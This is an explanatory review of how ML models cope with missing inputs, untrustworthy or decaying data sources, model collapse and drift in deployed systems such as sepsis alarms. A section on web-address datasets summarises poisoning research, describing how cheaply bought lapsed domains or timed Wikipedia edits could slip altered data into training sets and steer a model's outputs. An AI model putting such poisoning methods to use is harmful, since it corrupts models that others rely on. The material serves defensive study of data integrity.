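The timing of a gap can matter more than its size. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) studied models for a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the very hot gas, or plasma, needed for nuclear fusion. A sudden loss of control over the plasma, called a disruption, can damage the machine. The models use 150 milliseconds of sensor data to predict the electric current in the plasma 100 milliseconds later.

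Gupta trained four models on 200 runs of MAST, a former British tokamak, and tested them on 50 others. One was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries forward information from earlier steps. Setting a random half of the sensor values to zero raised its error by 57%, and forward-filling, which replaces each missing value with the last available one, removed nearly all of that increase. Losing the first 60% of the time window made no difference.

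Losing only the last tenth of the window raised the LSTM's error by 212%. Forward-filling, which repeats the last reading, cut the increase to 1.7% for that gap and 15% for a gap of one fifth. It couldn't make up for longer gaps, because an old reading is a good substitute only until something new happens. When half the window was missing, filling in the average was worse than leaving zeros.

XGBoost seemed much more robust, with an increase of at most 37%, but Gupta says this probably understates the damage. The model works from summary statistics such as the last value and the slope, and he altered those statistics instead of removing the readings themselves.

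The results changed again when Gupta used the predictions to raise alarms. With complete data, an alarm based on the LSTM came before 26 of the 50 disruptions. When the last quarter of the window was missing and set to zero, the alarm came before none of them. When the gap was filled with averages, it came before all 50, and with forward-filling it came before 48.

Gupta calls the use of averages a recovery, but the alarm caught nearly twice as many disruptions with averages filled in as with the real readings. The averages can't contain information that the real readings lacked. They may have made the predicted current drop in every run, which triggers the alarm. All 50 test runs ended in a disruption, so an alarm that always went off would also have scored 100%. Gupta notes that he could not calculate a false-alarm rate and that he tuned the alarm's threshold on the test runs. The result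 shows that how a gap is filled can completely change an alarm's behaviour, but it gives no good reason to prefer averages.

The heat and electromagnetic disturbance around a disruption can disable sensors, so there is reason to expect them to fail when their readings are most needed. However, the gaps Gupta found in 300 real MAST runs were mostly at the start of the run, where they hardly affected the LSTM. He simulated the dangerous gaps at the end of runs. Experts told him that sensors on other tokamaks more often fail after a disruption begins.

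In the plasma study, removing the measurement of the plasma current raised the models' errors by 28% to 140%. The study also describes what happened when the main current sensor failed at another tokamak, Alcator C-Mod. Its operators calculated the current from other magnetic sensors and predicted disruptions as well as before. Gupta's models had similar sensors among their inputs, so they may have had the information they needed without having learned to use it.

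### Switching to a spare sensor or model

If an operator has a spare sensor, the system has to notice the fault, switch over, and check that the spare works. Darvishi measured a median time of 213 milliseconds for this process on a prototype device. Diagnosis took 44 milliseconds, the switch itself took only 28, and checking the result took 132. Darvishi describes some of the figures as provisional, so the exact times may change. A tokamak needs 50 to 100 milliseconds of warning to shut down safely, so the full process would take too long there.

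Checking repairs afterwards is worth the time. Darvishi included repairs that ran normally but didn't solve the problem. The system wrongly accepted 7.4% of repairs as successful without the check and 1.1% with it.

A bank usually can't install a second copy of someone else's data feed, but it can keep a second model. Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe such a system at Trustly, a payments company that relies on data from customers' banks. It has three levels:

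- If a group of features fails, the system switches to a fallback model trained without that group.
- If the main model is slow or briefly unavailable, the system may call it again, depending on the payment and the time left.
- If none of these models can answer, a small model built into the payment software makes the decision.

Time limits complicate the second level. If a payment needs an answer within 300 milliseconds and the system waits 100 milliseconds for each attempt, three failed attempts use up all the time. Polleti and colleagues suggest running a fallback model alongside the main one for large payments, so that its answer is ready if the main model fails. Doing this for every payment would waste computing power.

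The argument that fallback models fail more predictably is more convincing for corrupted features than for missing ones. A model that never used the failed features keeps the accuracy it had in testing, while the main model loses accuracy. If features are missing, engineers can measure that loss in advance by removing them in a test, as Kurosawa and Gupta did. Corrupted features can go wrong in so many ways that no test covers them all, but none of these affects a model that doesn't use them.

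Even a fallback model's accuracy is predictable only if the cases stay the same as in testing. If thieves take advantage of the outage, the model will receive more fraudulent cases than it did in testing.

The fallback models are also less accurate than the main model. Polleti and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a model finds fraud without flagging legitimate payments. The worst of the ordinary fallback models scored about 9% below the main model, and the small built-in model scored about 58% below it. Fewer than one payment in ten million reached the built-in model. The paper doesn't compare fallback models with a main model trained with dropout, so it doesn't show which approach loses less accuracy.

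The number of fallback models can grow quickly. With N groups of features, there are 2^N − 2 combinations in which some groups work and others don't, which is 6 for three groups, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten. The paper gives the number as N!, which is correct for two or three groups but too high for more, reaching 3.6 million for ten. Engineers can drop many of these models. If a model that uses only group C does as well as one that uses B and C, the bank needs only the first, which also keeps working when B fails.

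In the earlier example, a fallback model that doesn't use distance would cost the bank as much during the outage as a retrained model. But using the fallback leaves the main model unchanged, so the bank can switch back as soon as the feed works again.

### Weather forecasts without one instrument

Weather forecasters have long used similar tests, called data-denial experiments, to find out how much each instrument contributes. They run the forecasting system without one instrument's data and see how much the error rises.

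In *FuXiWeather2*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing inputs on a machine-learned system that estimates the current state of the atmosphere and forecasts the next ten days. Each estimate combines new observations with the system's own six-hour forecast, so losing an instrument can also affect later estimates. The tests covered July 2023 to June 2024.

Xu and colleagues compared two versions of the part of the system that takes in observations. The first was trained only on real satellite data, in which three types of observation were often missing. Two came from microwave instruments on a Chinese weather satellite, and the third was radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. For the second, they filled the gaps in the training data with readings simulated by physical models.

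Removing any of the three did little harm to the first version, and some of its estimates improved. The second version got much worse without them, especially without radio occultation. But when both versions received all the observations, the second was more accurate for almost every variable.

According to Xu and colleagues, the first version had probably seen these observations too rarely to learn to use them, which is why it could do without them. A weather service that used the first version to decide which satellite feed it could lose would badly underrate all three.

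The second version may exaggerate their value, because the simulated readings lacked the errors of real ones and the system may have learned to rely on them too heavily. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that such tests on a machine-learned system do not simply measure an observation's importance. The results depend on both the instrument and the training data.

Gupta found that removing two tokamak instruments that were missing about 15% of the time raised the models' errors by less than 20%. Gupta suggests that the models had learned to work without them, but the increase may also be small because the instruments provide little information about the plasma current.

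### Stale readings, shared causes and undetected faults

A feed can also keep sending an old value. If the vendor's merchant file stops updating, every shop still has a score between 0 and 1. Brandt and colleagues' stuck sensors don't quite reproduce this, because they hold a preset value instead of the last normal reading, and none of the ten faults delays the data. Gupta's forward-filling creates old readings, but only within a window of 150 milliseconds.

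Ahmed (2026), in *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting*, gives a model that forecasts asthma attacks the time since each reading and a marker for missing values. The model gives less weight to older data. On simulated patients, it ranked risks slightly less well than an ordinary transformer. The transformer also received the time since each reading, so the comparison doesn't show whether that information helps. Testing this would require comparing the same model with and without it.

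Ahmed also points out that patients may stop reporting their symptoms just when they get worse. Most removal tests delete data at random, so the gaps are unrelated to the outcome. Dropout training has the same drawback, because it can teach a model to ignore gaps that are a warning sign.

Several inputs may fail together because they share equipment. In Gupta's data, the two instruments with the most gaps had identical shares of missing data in every run he sampled, because one trigger started both. Two instruments that are each missing 15% of the time will both be missing about 2% of the time if they fail independently, but 15% of the time if they share a trigger. Gupta tested the loss of whole groups of related sensors, which raised the LSTM's error by up to 26%. Brandt and colleagues corrupted only one sensor at a time. Kurosawa removed up to seven, but chose them at random, whereas a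 break in a borehole fibre could cut off all the sensors below it.

Methods that reconstruct a missing input from the others are especially vulnerable to failures that affect several inputs at once. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* describes one such method, SMIL, that stays reasonably accurate when one input is missing but gets worse when several are.

Most of the remedies also depend on knowing which input has failed. Gupta's program filled exactly the values he had removed, using his own record of them. Trustly's system switches models once a group of features is flagged as unhealthy. If the location feed returns zero and nobody notices, the bank will neither fill the gap nor switch to the fallback model.

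Darvishi's system has to find the faults itself, using measurements from the sensors, the processor and the network as well as the model's outputs. It identified 94.9% of the sensor faults in the test data and wrongly reported a change in the data in 3.4% of those cases. Darvishi created these faults deliberately, and they were of the same general kinds as those in the training data, so the detection rate for a new kind of fault could be much lower.

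## Studies of untrustworthy and unsuitable data sources

An untrustworthy source may be wrong, or it may be accurate but unsuited to the task. It may also have been sound when the operator chose it, but somebody has since changed it.

The hospital records that Zhou and colleagues studied showed only about half the true vaccination rate. Nobody could have found this error by studying the records alone.

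McGraw and colleagues describe how an accurate source can be unsuitable. Suppose all the dog photos in a training set are high-resolution stock images, and most of the cat photos come from Facebook memes. Every photo and label is correct, but a classifier that also receives the camera data may learn to tell dogs from cats by the type of image file.

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured a similar problem while counting websites that opt out of AI training. Common Crawl, a free archive of webpages that many AI developers use, is an obvious source of domains for such a count, but its list leaves out websites that block its crawler, the program that collects the pages, and blocking that crawler is one way to opt out. Lawenda compared the Slovak part of the list with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the national registry and found that the list misses about a third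 of the opt-outs. The list also exaggerates the role of default settings of web platforms and hosting companies, which account for 71% of its opt-outs but no more than 30% of those in the random sample. Checking the list for errors would not have revealed either problem, because the domains on it are real and it contains no errors that matter.

### Datasets made of web addresses

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone training on one downloads the images separately. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage curators from distributing the images themselves. The list stays the same, but the current owner of each address can change what it returns.

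In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared 2018 and 2023 downloads of a list of 3.3 million captioned images. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites often resize or re-encode their images, so most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed harmlessly.

A web page is a bad training example if its label is out of date. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reviews datasets of text messages that lure people to fraudulent websites. These websites often last less than 24 hours. The reviewers checked 50 random websites from the datasets and found that nearly all were now benign. Security companies also redirect some fraudulent addresses to safe pages of their own. Anyone who downloads the pages today and keeps the old labels will teach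 a model that ordinary pages are fraudulent.

In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 122 million documents from 26 crawls of German university websites between 2012 and 2025. For legal reasons, they publish the documents' addresses and descriptions but not the text. In August 2026, they tried to re-download 10,000 of the webpages and 10,000 of the PDFs.

| Result in August 2026 | Webpages | PDFs |
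|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | 36% | 40% |
| Downloaded, with largely the same text | 9% | 25% |
| Downloaded, with exactly the same text | 5% | 8% |
| Downloaded, among documents from February 2013 | 19% | 18% |
| Downloaded, among documents from June 2025 | 75% | 83% |

Some of the missing documents still exist, but the download program skipped them because it obeyed websites' current rules against crawlers. About three quarters of the webpages that did load no longer had mostly the same text. Rewritten pages are harder for an operator to detect than missing ones because they still download successfully.

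It is hard to predict how fast such a list will decay. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates from earlier crawls of the same university websites that about 27% of addresses drop out of the crawls each year. At that rate, 70% of the June 2025 addresses would remain after 14 months, which is close to what Idahl and colleagues found. But less than 2% of the 2013 addresses would remain, and Idahl and colleagues could still download 19% of the webpages. One reason may be that crawlers find pages by following links. An old page that nobody links to any more drops out of the crawls even though its address still works.

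Dead links also affect which examples end up in a dataset. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a list of links to labelled photos. Whenever a photo failed to download, the program tried another link, until it had 100,000 complete images. The collection has the intended number of images, but it favours websites that keep old photos online and allow automatic downloads.

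### From a dead address to a false one

A dead web address can start working again under a new owner, because people rent domain names and must renew them. Suppose a photographer lets her domain lapse, and programs that download the dataset record her images as missing. Somebody else then registers the domain and puts different images at the old addresses. The downloads succeed again, but they now pair the old captions with the new images. An operator who watches only the number of missing files will think the problem has gone away.

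In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. They altered only 1,000 images in their own copy, and the resulting model misclassified their chosen target image in 60% of trials. Joint guidance published by the NSA and its partners in 2025 repeats the $60 figure as the low end and puts the cost of an effective attack at roughly $1,000 in many cases.

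New datasets have the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had lapsed by the day it was released. That day, an attacker could have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks of this kind and found none. In the 2018 list, they found one domain whose new owner, a speculator, answered every image request with an advertisement instead of the original images. The speculator probably had no interest in AI, but a fresh download of the dataset would have included the advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains with altered images, so they could have missed an attack there.

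Wikipedia has a related problem because it regularly publishes complete copies of its articles, and many developers train models on them. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a copy made before then preserves it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with good timing could get false edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a copy, a figure the 2025 guidance also repeats. The researchers expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker below 6.5%, so the estimate is closer to an upper bound than a prediction.

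### Sources that refuse AI crawlers

Website owners also withdraw their pages from AI developers on purpose. Most do so through robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, though some websites also block crawlers that identify themselves as belonging to an AI company.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) studied 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public training datasets. In mid-2023, about 1% of their text came from websites that completely barred at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites it reached nearly 45%. These figures overstate the loss for any one developer, because a website counts as restricted even if it bars only one crawler. OpenAI's crawlers faced far more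 restrictions than Google's or Meta's.

Three later studies counted websites instead of text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) looked at the most visited websites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million mostly ordinary websites in five countries.

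| Websites | Date | Share that restrict AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand most visited | September 2025 | 25.2% bar OpenAI's training crawler | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Million most visited | September 2025 | 10.6% bar OpenAI's training crawler | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Reputable news | 2025 | 60.0% bar at least one AI crawler | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Misinformation | 2025 | 9.1% bar at least one AI crawler | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
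| German sites in Common Crawl | October 2026 | 0.70% opt out of AI training | Lawenda |
| Czech sites in Common Crawl | October 2026 | 3.82% opt out of AI training | Lawenda |

Most websites remain open to AI crawlers, but those that have closed are disproportionately popular and reliable. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sampled 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, so misinformation sites made up 17% of the total. If a developer dropped every site that bars any AI crawler, 1,391 reputable and 627 misinformation sites would remain, and the misinformation share would rise to 31%. The sample does not reflect how much text each site has or how common such sites are on the web, but dropping the closed sites clearly raises the share of misinformation.

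It is less clear whether blocking has made training data worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a public dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Text from news sources rated highly for factual accuracy fell from 0.46% of the 2020 release to 0.26% of the 2025 release. The wave of blocking began only in 2023, so part of the decline may have other causes. Over a similar period, the share of text that a model rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Some newspapers that block other AI companies allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals, so a large company can still have access to a source that a public dataset has lost.

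Website owners often didn't choose to withdraw their sites. In the Czech list, default settings of platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs. When a company switches the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' websites have it, compared with at most 2.1% when customers have to switch it on themselves. A developer could therefore lose or regain thousands of sources at once if a large platform changed its default.

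### Documents fetched for an answer

Fewer websites block retrieval than block training. Among the million most visited, 6.5% barred the crawler that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, while 10.6% barred OpenAI's training crawler. An assistant may therefore be able to quote a newspaper that its developer is not allowed to train on.

An assistant with access to documents may still fail to find a good one or choose badly between conflicting ones. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant what a transfer costs. The search returns the bank's official fee list from last year, which gives $5, and three forum posts, which give $8. The official list is authentic but may be out of date. The posts may be right, or they may all repeat one person's guess. Preferring official documents gives $5 and following the majority gives $8, but neither rule establishes today's fee. An expiry date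 on the official list would settle whether to trust it, if the bank recorded one and the assistant reads it.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The auditors asked 11 leading language models about claims known to be false, and 28% of the answers contained false information. Since the auditors chose questions that invite errors, the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower. The figure also combines errors that came from training data or fetched pages with errors the models made on their own.

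### Models that learn from their own outputs

A model can also make its own source of data untrustworthy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat the patients it flags, which prevents the problem in some of them. The model then appears to overestimate the risk when its predictions are compared with the outcomes.

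Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk, and treatment prevents half of the 40 expected cases. The records show 20 cases, so a new model trained on them learns a risk of 20%. If doctors then treat fewer of these patients, cases rise again. The records are accurate, but they show what happens to patients who get treatment, and the doctor needs to know what would happen without it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how the developers of a Scottish model faced this problem when they built its fourth version, because family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might have acted on them.

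Language models can affect each other in a similar way through the web, if one model's text ends up in the next model's training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline model collapse. Rare cases are the first to disappear. If on average one in 1,000 of a model's sentences is of a certain kind, and the model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them is of that kind. A successor trained only on those sentences can't recover the missing kind.

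In one study, researchers trained successive versions of OPT-125m, a small language model, each on text that the previous version had written. Later versions produced more of the text that the first model was most likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, arguing that developers usually add new data to the old instead of replacing it. They studied a simple linear model in which every generation adds some random error. The table shows roughly how the error builds up, with the first generation's error set to 1.

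| What each new model learns from | Error added by generation i | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output, always the same amount | 1 | 100 |
| Only the latest model's output, with more of it each time | 1/i | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1/i² | 1.6 |

In the last row, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i and the squared error by 1/i². The total in that row never exceeds about 1.64, while the totals in the other two rows grow without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) later proved a stronger version of this contrast for linear regression, in which collapse is certain if each batch replaces the last and almost surely does not happen if all the data are kept.

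Real models mostly behaved as the linear model predicts. Keeping all the data prevented any rise in error for small language models that wrote children's stories. For a model that generated faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that some researchers think accumulating data only delays collapse. The dispute is partly about definitions. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most dramatic predictions unrealistic but take the loss of rare cases seriously. Schaeffer also worked on the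 2024 reply, so they are not neutral, but the loss of rare cases is the one harm that both sides accept.

Whether training data are synthetic may matter less than where they originated. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model's own data come only from stable sources. It collapses if data from an unstable source reach it through any chain of other models. A developer would therefore need to trace the data back several steps, which few provenance records allow.

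### Testing the remedies

The most precise remedy for changing datasets is for the curator to publish a hash of each file, so that anyone who downloads the dataset can discard the files that don't match. This stops an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and swaps the images. But on the 2018 image list, it would also have discarded 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online, and most of the discarded images were probably harmless. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes such as resizing and would keep more of the harmless images, but an attacker can design an altered image that still matches.

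Hashes help only if they cover the images themselves and somebody checks them. LAION-5B, a collection of billions of image addresses, came with hashes of the addresses and captions, which stayed the same if an image changed. Two older datasets of faces did have image hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download programs for each, only one of the six checked them. After their warning, six datasets added image hashes, but three others released later had none.

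Even an unchanged file can produce different data. Of the PDFs that Idahl and colleagues downloaded, 56% were identical to the originals. Only 36% of those identical files gave the same text as before, because the software that reads text from page images doesn't always produce the same result. An operator could hash the extracted text as well, but then even a single misread comma would be flagged as a change.

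Neither a hash nor a digital signature corrects a file that was already wrong, like the vendor's merchant scores. *Theia* warns that some servers return an error page in place of a photo, which a careless program then saves as an image file. If a curator signs that file, it will pass every later check of its hash and signature. Trying to open the file as an image would expose the error page, but finding a wrong caption on a genuine photo requires a comparison with something outside the file, as it did for the vaccination records.

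Provenance records can show when a source changed hands, or that a domain is younger than the dataset that lists it. The 2025 guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed details about who made a media file and how, but acknowledges that they don't show whether the content is true. A correct record of where data came from can also fail to show who was responsible for the data. For example, a robots.txt file comes from the website's own address even when the platform wrote it. Idahl and colleagues point out that two crawls of a website may differ because the website changed or because the crawler worked differently, so a record also needs to cover the collection method.

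Some curators avoid the problem by keeping their own copies. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archives all its images, which is easier for works out of copyright. It cites a Pew Research estimate that about 38% of webpages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. An archived copy can't disappear or change without the curator's knowledge, but it is a poor source for information that needs updating. A hash check can confirm that a saved list of fees is unaltered, but not that the fees are current.

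Ordinary webpages usually have no trusted original to compare with, so the 2025 guidance recommends relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a caption only if many websites pair it with the same image. This works well when the sources are independent. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, even though the agreement makes it look more reliable.

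Copying is common enough to make a simple count of sources misleading. About three quarters of the opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists come from one decision by a dominant platform. Lawenda could tell because the files matched the platform's template, but template matching can't detect copying when people have retold a false claim in their own words. Relying on agreement also fails when only one source has new information. On the day the bank changes its transfer fee, its own website shows the new fee while every other page that mentions the fee is out of date.

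## Observation of deployed models and reports from the people who run them

Researchers study how well models keep performing over months or years in two ways. Some record a model's outputs while a hospital or company is using them. More often, researchers take years of archived data, train a model on the early part and test it on the later part, as if it had been in use during that time. This kind of replay takes few resources and the labels are already available, but it leaves out what happens when people act on the model's predictions, repair its inputs or switch it off.

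### How models age in replayed data

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, replayed 32 datasets. They predicted flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they tried four standard kinds of model, which makes 128 combinations. They picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model some random time later. Then they divided the later error by the error at the start:

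relative error = mean squared error at a given age / mean squared error when new

Repeating this thousands of times showed that the error grew as models aged in 91% of the combinations. Some models declined gradually, and others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In a few cases the typical error stayed low while the spread between good and bad predictions widened, which an operator who watches only the average would miss.

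How long a model stayed accurate depended heavily on its type. On one dataset, a neural network failed after about a year, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Some models stayed accurate even though their data visibly drifted. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift alone is not enough to explain failures or to decide when to retrain.

The 91% figure is weaker evidence about deployed models than it seems. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, so many of the 128 results are closely related. The paper doesn't state how large a rise in error counted as degradation. For stocks, part of the rise may come from measuring squared error in dollars, which quadruples if a share price doubles and the model is still off by the same percentage. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for pathology departments, warns that the 91% is not an estimate of how many pathology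 tools will degrade.

The replay also differs from practice in two ways. Vela and colleagues chose datasets without gaps or abrupt changes, which rules out disappearing inputs and many pipeline faults, so live models may do worse. They also did not retrain the models over time, as many operators would have, so live models may instead do better. The replay does not show which effect is larger.

Somewhat unexpectedly, errors in predicting flight delays and patient waiting times followed a yearly cycle, although the data showed no obvious seasons. An operator who compares this month's error with last month's could mistake this cycle for model decay. Training on a short history made the cycle worse. For example, a weather model trained on three months of data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

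### When a hospital replaced its record system

Medicine has the best field evidence, because hospitals keep detailed records and eventually learn what happened to most patients. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) replayed intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The hospital changed its record software in 2008, and almost every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. A model that read item 211 would have stopped receiving heart rate data that year, although nurses were still measuring it.

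The models used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die there. Nestor and colleagues retrained them every year on all earlier data and tested them on the next year's data. The table gives the largest fall in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk.

| Model | Largest fall with the original codes | Largest fall with grouped codes |
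|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a network designed for data with gaps | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For the last column, experts sorted the 181 codes into 68 clinical groups, so that both heart-rate codes went into one feature. Yearly retraining was a poor substitute for this grouping, because the training data from before the switch contained only the old codes. Even after the switch, most of the models recovered slowly. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data.

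The experts had both sets of codes in front of them when they grouped them. A hospital planning a software change could do the same in advance, if whoever plans it knows which models read the old codes. The fall of 0.29 is therefore what happens when nobody maps the codes, and it isn't evidence of how often hospitals forget to.

The same replay measured how much shuffling the years together inflates a model's apparent performance. Most researchers using these records have had to shuffle them, because the public version hides the real dates to protect patients. With the original codes, the random forest's AUC was 0.82 on shuffled data and averaged 0.76 when it was trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. With grouped codes, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

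A model can also decay without its AUC changing. Nestor and colleagues cite a study by Davis and colleagues of models that predicted kidney injury over nine years. The models largely kept their performance, but their calibration got worse, meaning that the predicted risks no longer matched how often the injury occurred. Suppose a model starts giving every patient twice their true risk. It still ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUC doesn't change, but a rule to treat everyone above 20% now includes people whose true risk is just over 10%.

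### A sepsis alarm in live use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, offers a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built the first version on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

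Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital checked the scores that Epic's sepsis prediction model gave patients admitted in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on the vendor's fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

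The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show five years of drift. The Michigan team ignored scores from after a clinician had stepped in, and it defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. On that account, the main problem from the start was an unsuitable source of labels.

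In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say one possible reason for the poor results of the model's first version is that it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on the order partly repeats what the doctor knows.

#### The first weeks of COVID-19

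In April 2020 the Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted live alerts at 24 hospitals around the time of their first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it.

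Part of this rise came from a fall in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634, after the hospitals cancelled routine operations. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen to 14% with no additional alerts. But the number of alerts also rose, from 953 a day to 1,363.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the episode to what this report calls concept drift. Fever had been a sign of bacterial sepsis, but now it was often a sign of COVID-19. One co-author chairs the committee that switched the model off and so knew the case well. The explanation is plausible, but the letter gives no accuracy figures, and the count of alerts at 24 hospitals didn't measure accuracy either. Many of the remaining patients were severely ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been right,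 though even correct alerts are a burden when nurses have no time to answer them.

#### The second version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. The 2026 study followed it in live use over 227,091 hospital visits, while the old version kept scoring the same patients in the background. This is a better design than a replay because both versions received the data as it arrived, and neither could benefit from later corrections to the records.

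The new version did better at all four health systems, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The table shows how much it varied between them. The alert threshold is the score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold | Patients with an alert who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
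|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Moving a model to another hospital can change its results as much as years of ageing might. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern at other hospitals, where the model did worse if there were more patients with sepsis, cancer or several illnesses.

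The last column concerns missing inputs. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This is a fair test of the model as Epic recommends using it, but the AUC of 0.82 at Michigan leaves out almost a third of the sepsis cases there. The follow-up was also short, from two months at Emory to about 17 in Oregon, so the study can't show how the new version performs over a longer period.

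A model's measured accuracy also depends on the unit of measurement. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) retrospectively evaluated the new version's scores on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. The second method is closer to the situation of a nurse who looks at one score at one moment. The difference of 0.24 is nearly as large as the worst fall in Nestor's replay, even though the data did not change. Anyone who compares a model's accuracy across years has to check that the evaluation method stayed the same.

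### Shifted inputs and steady accuracy

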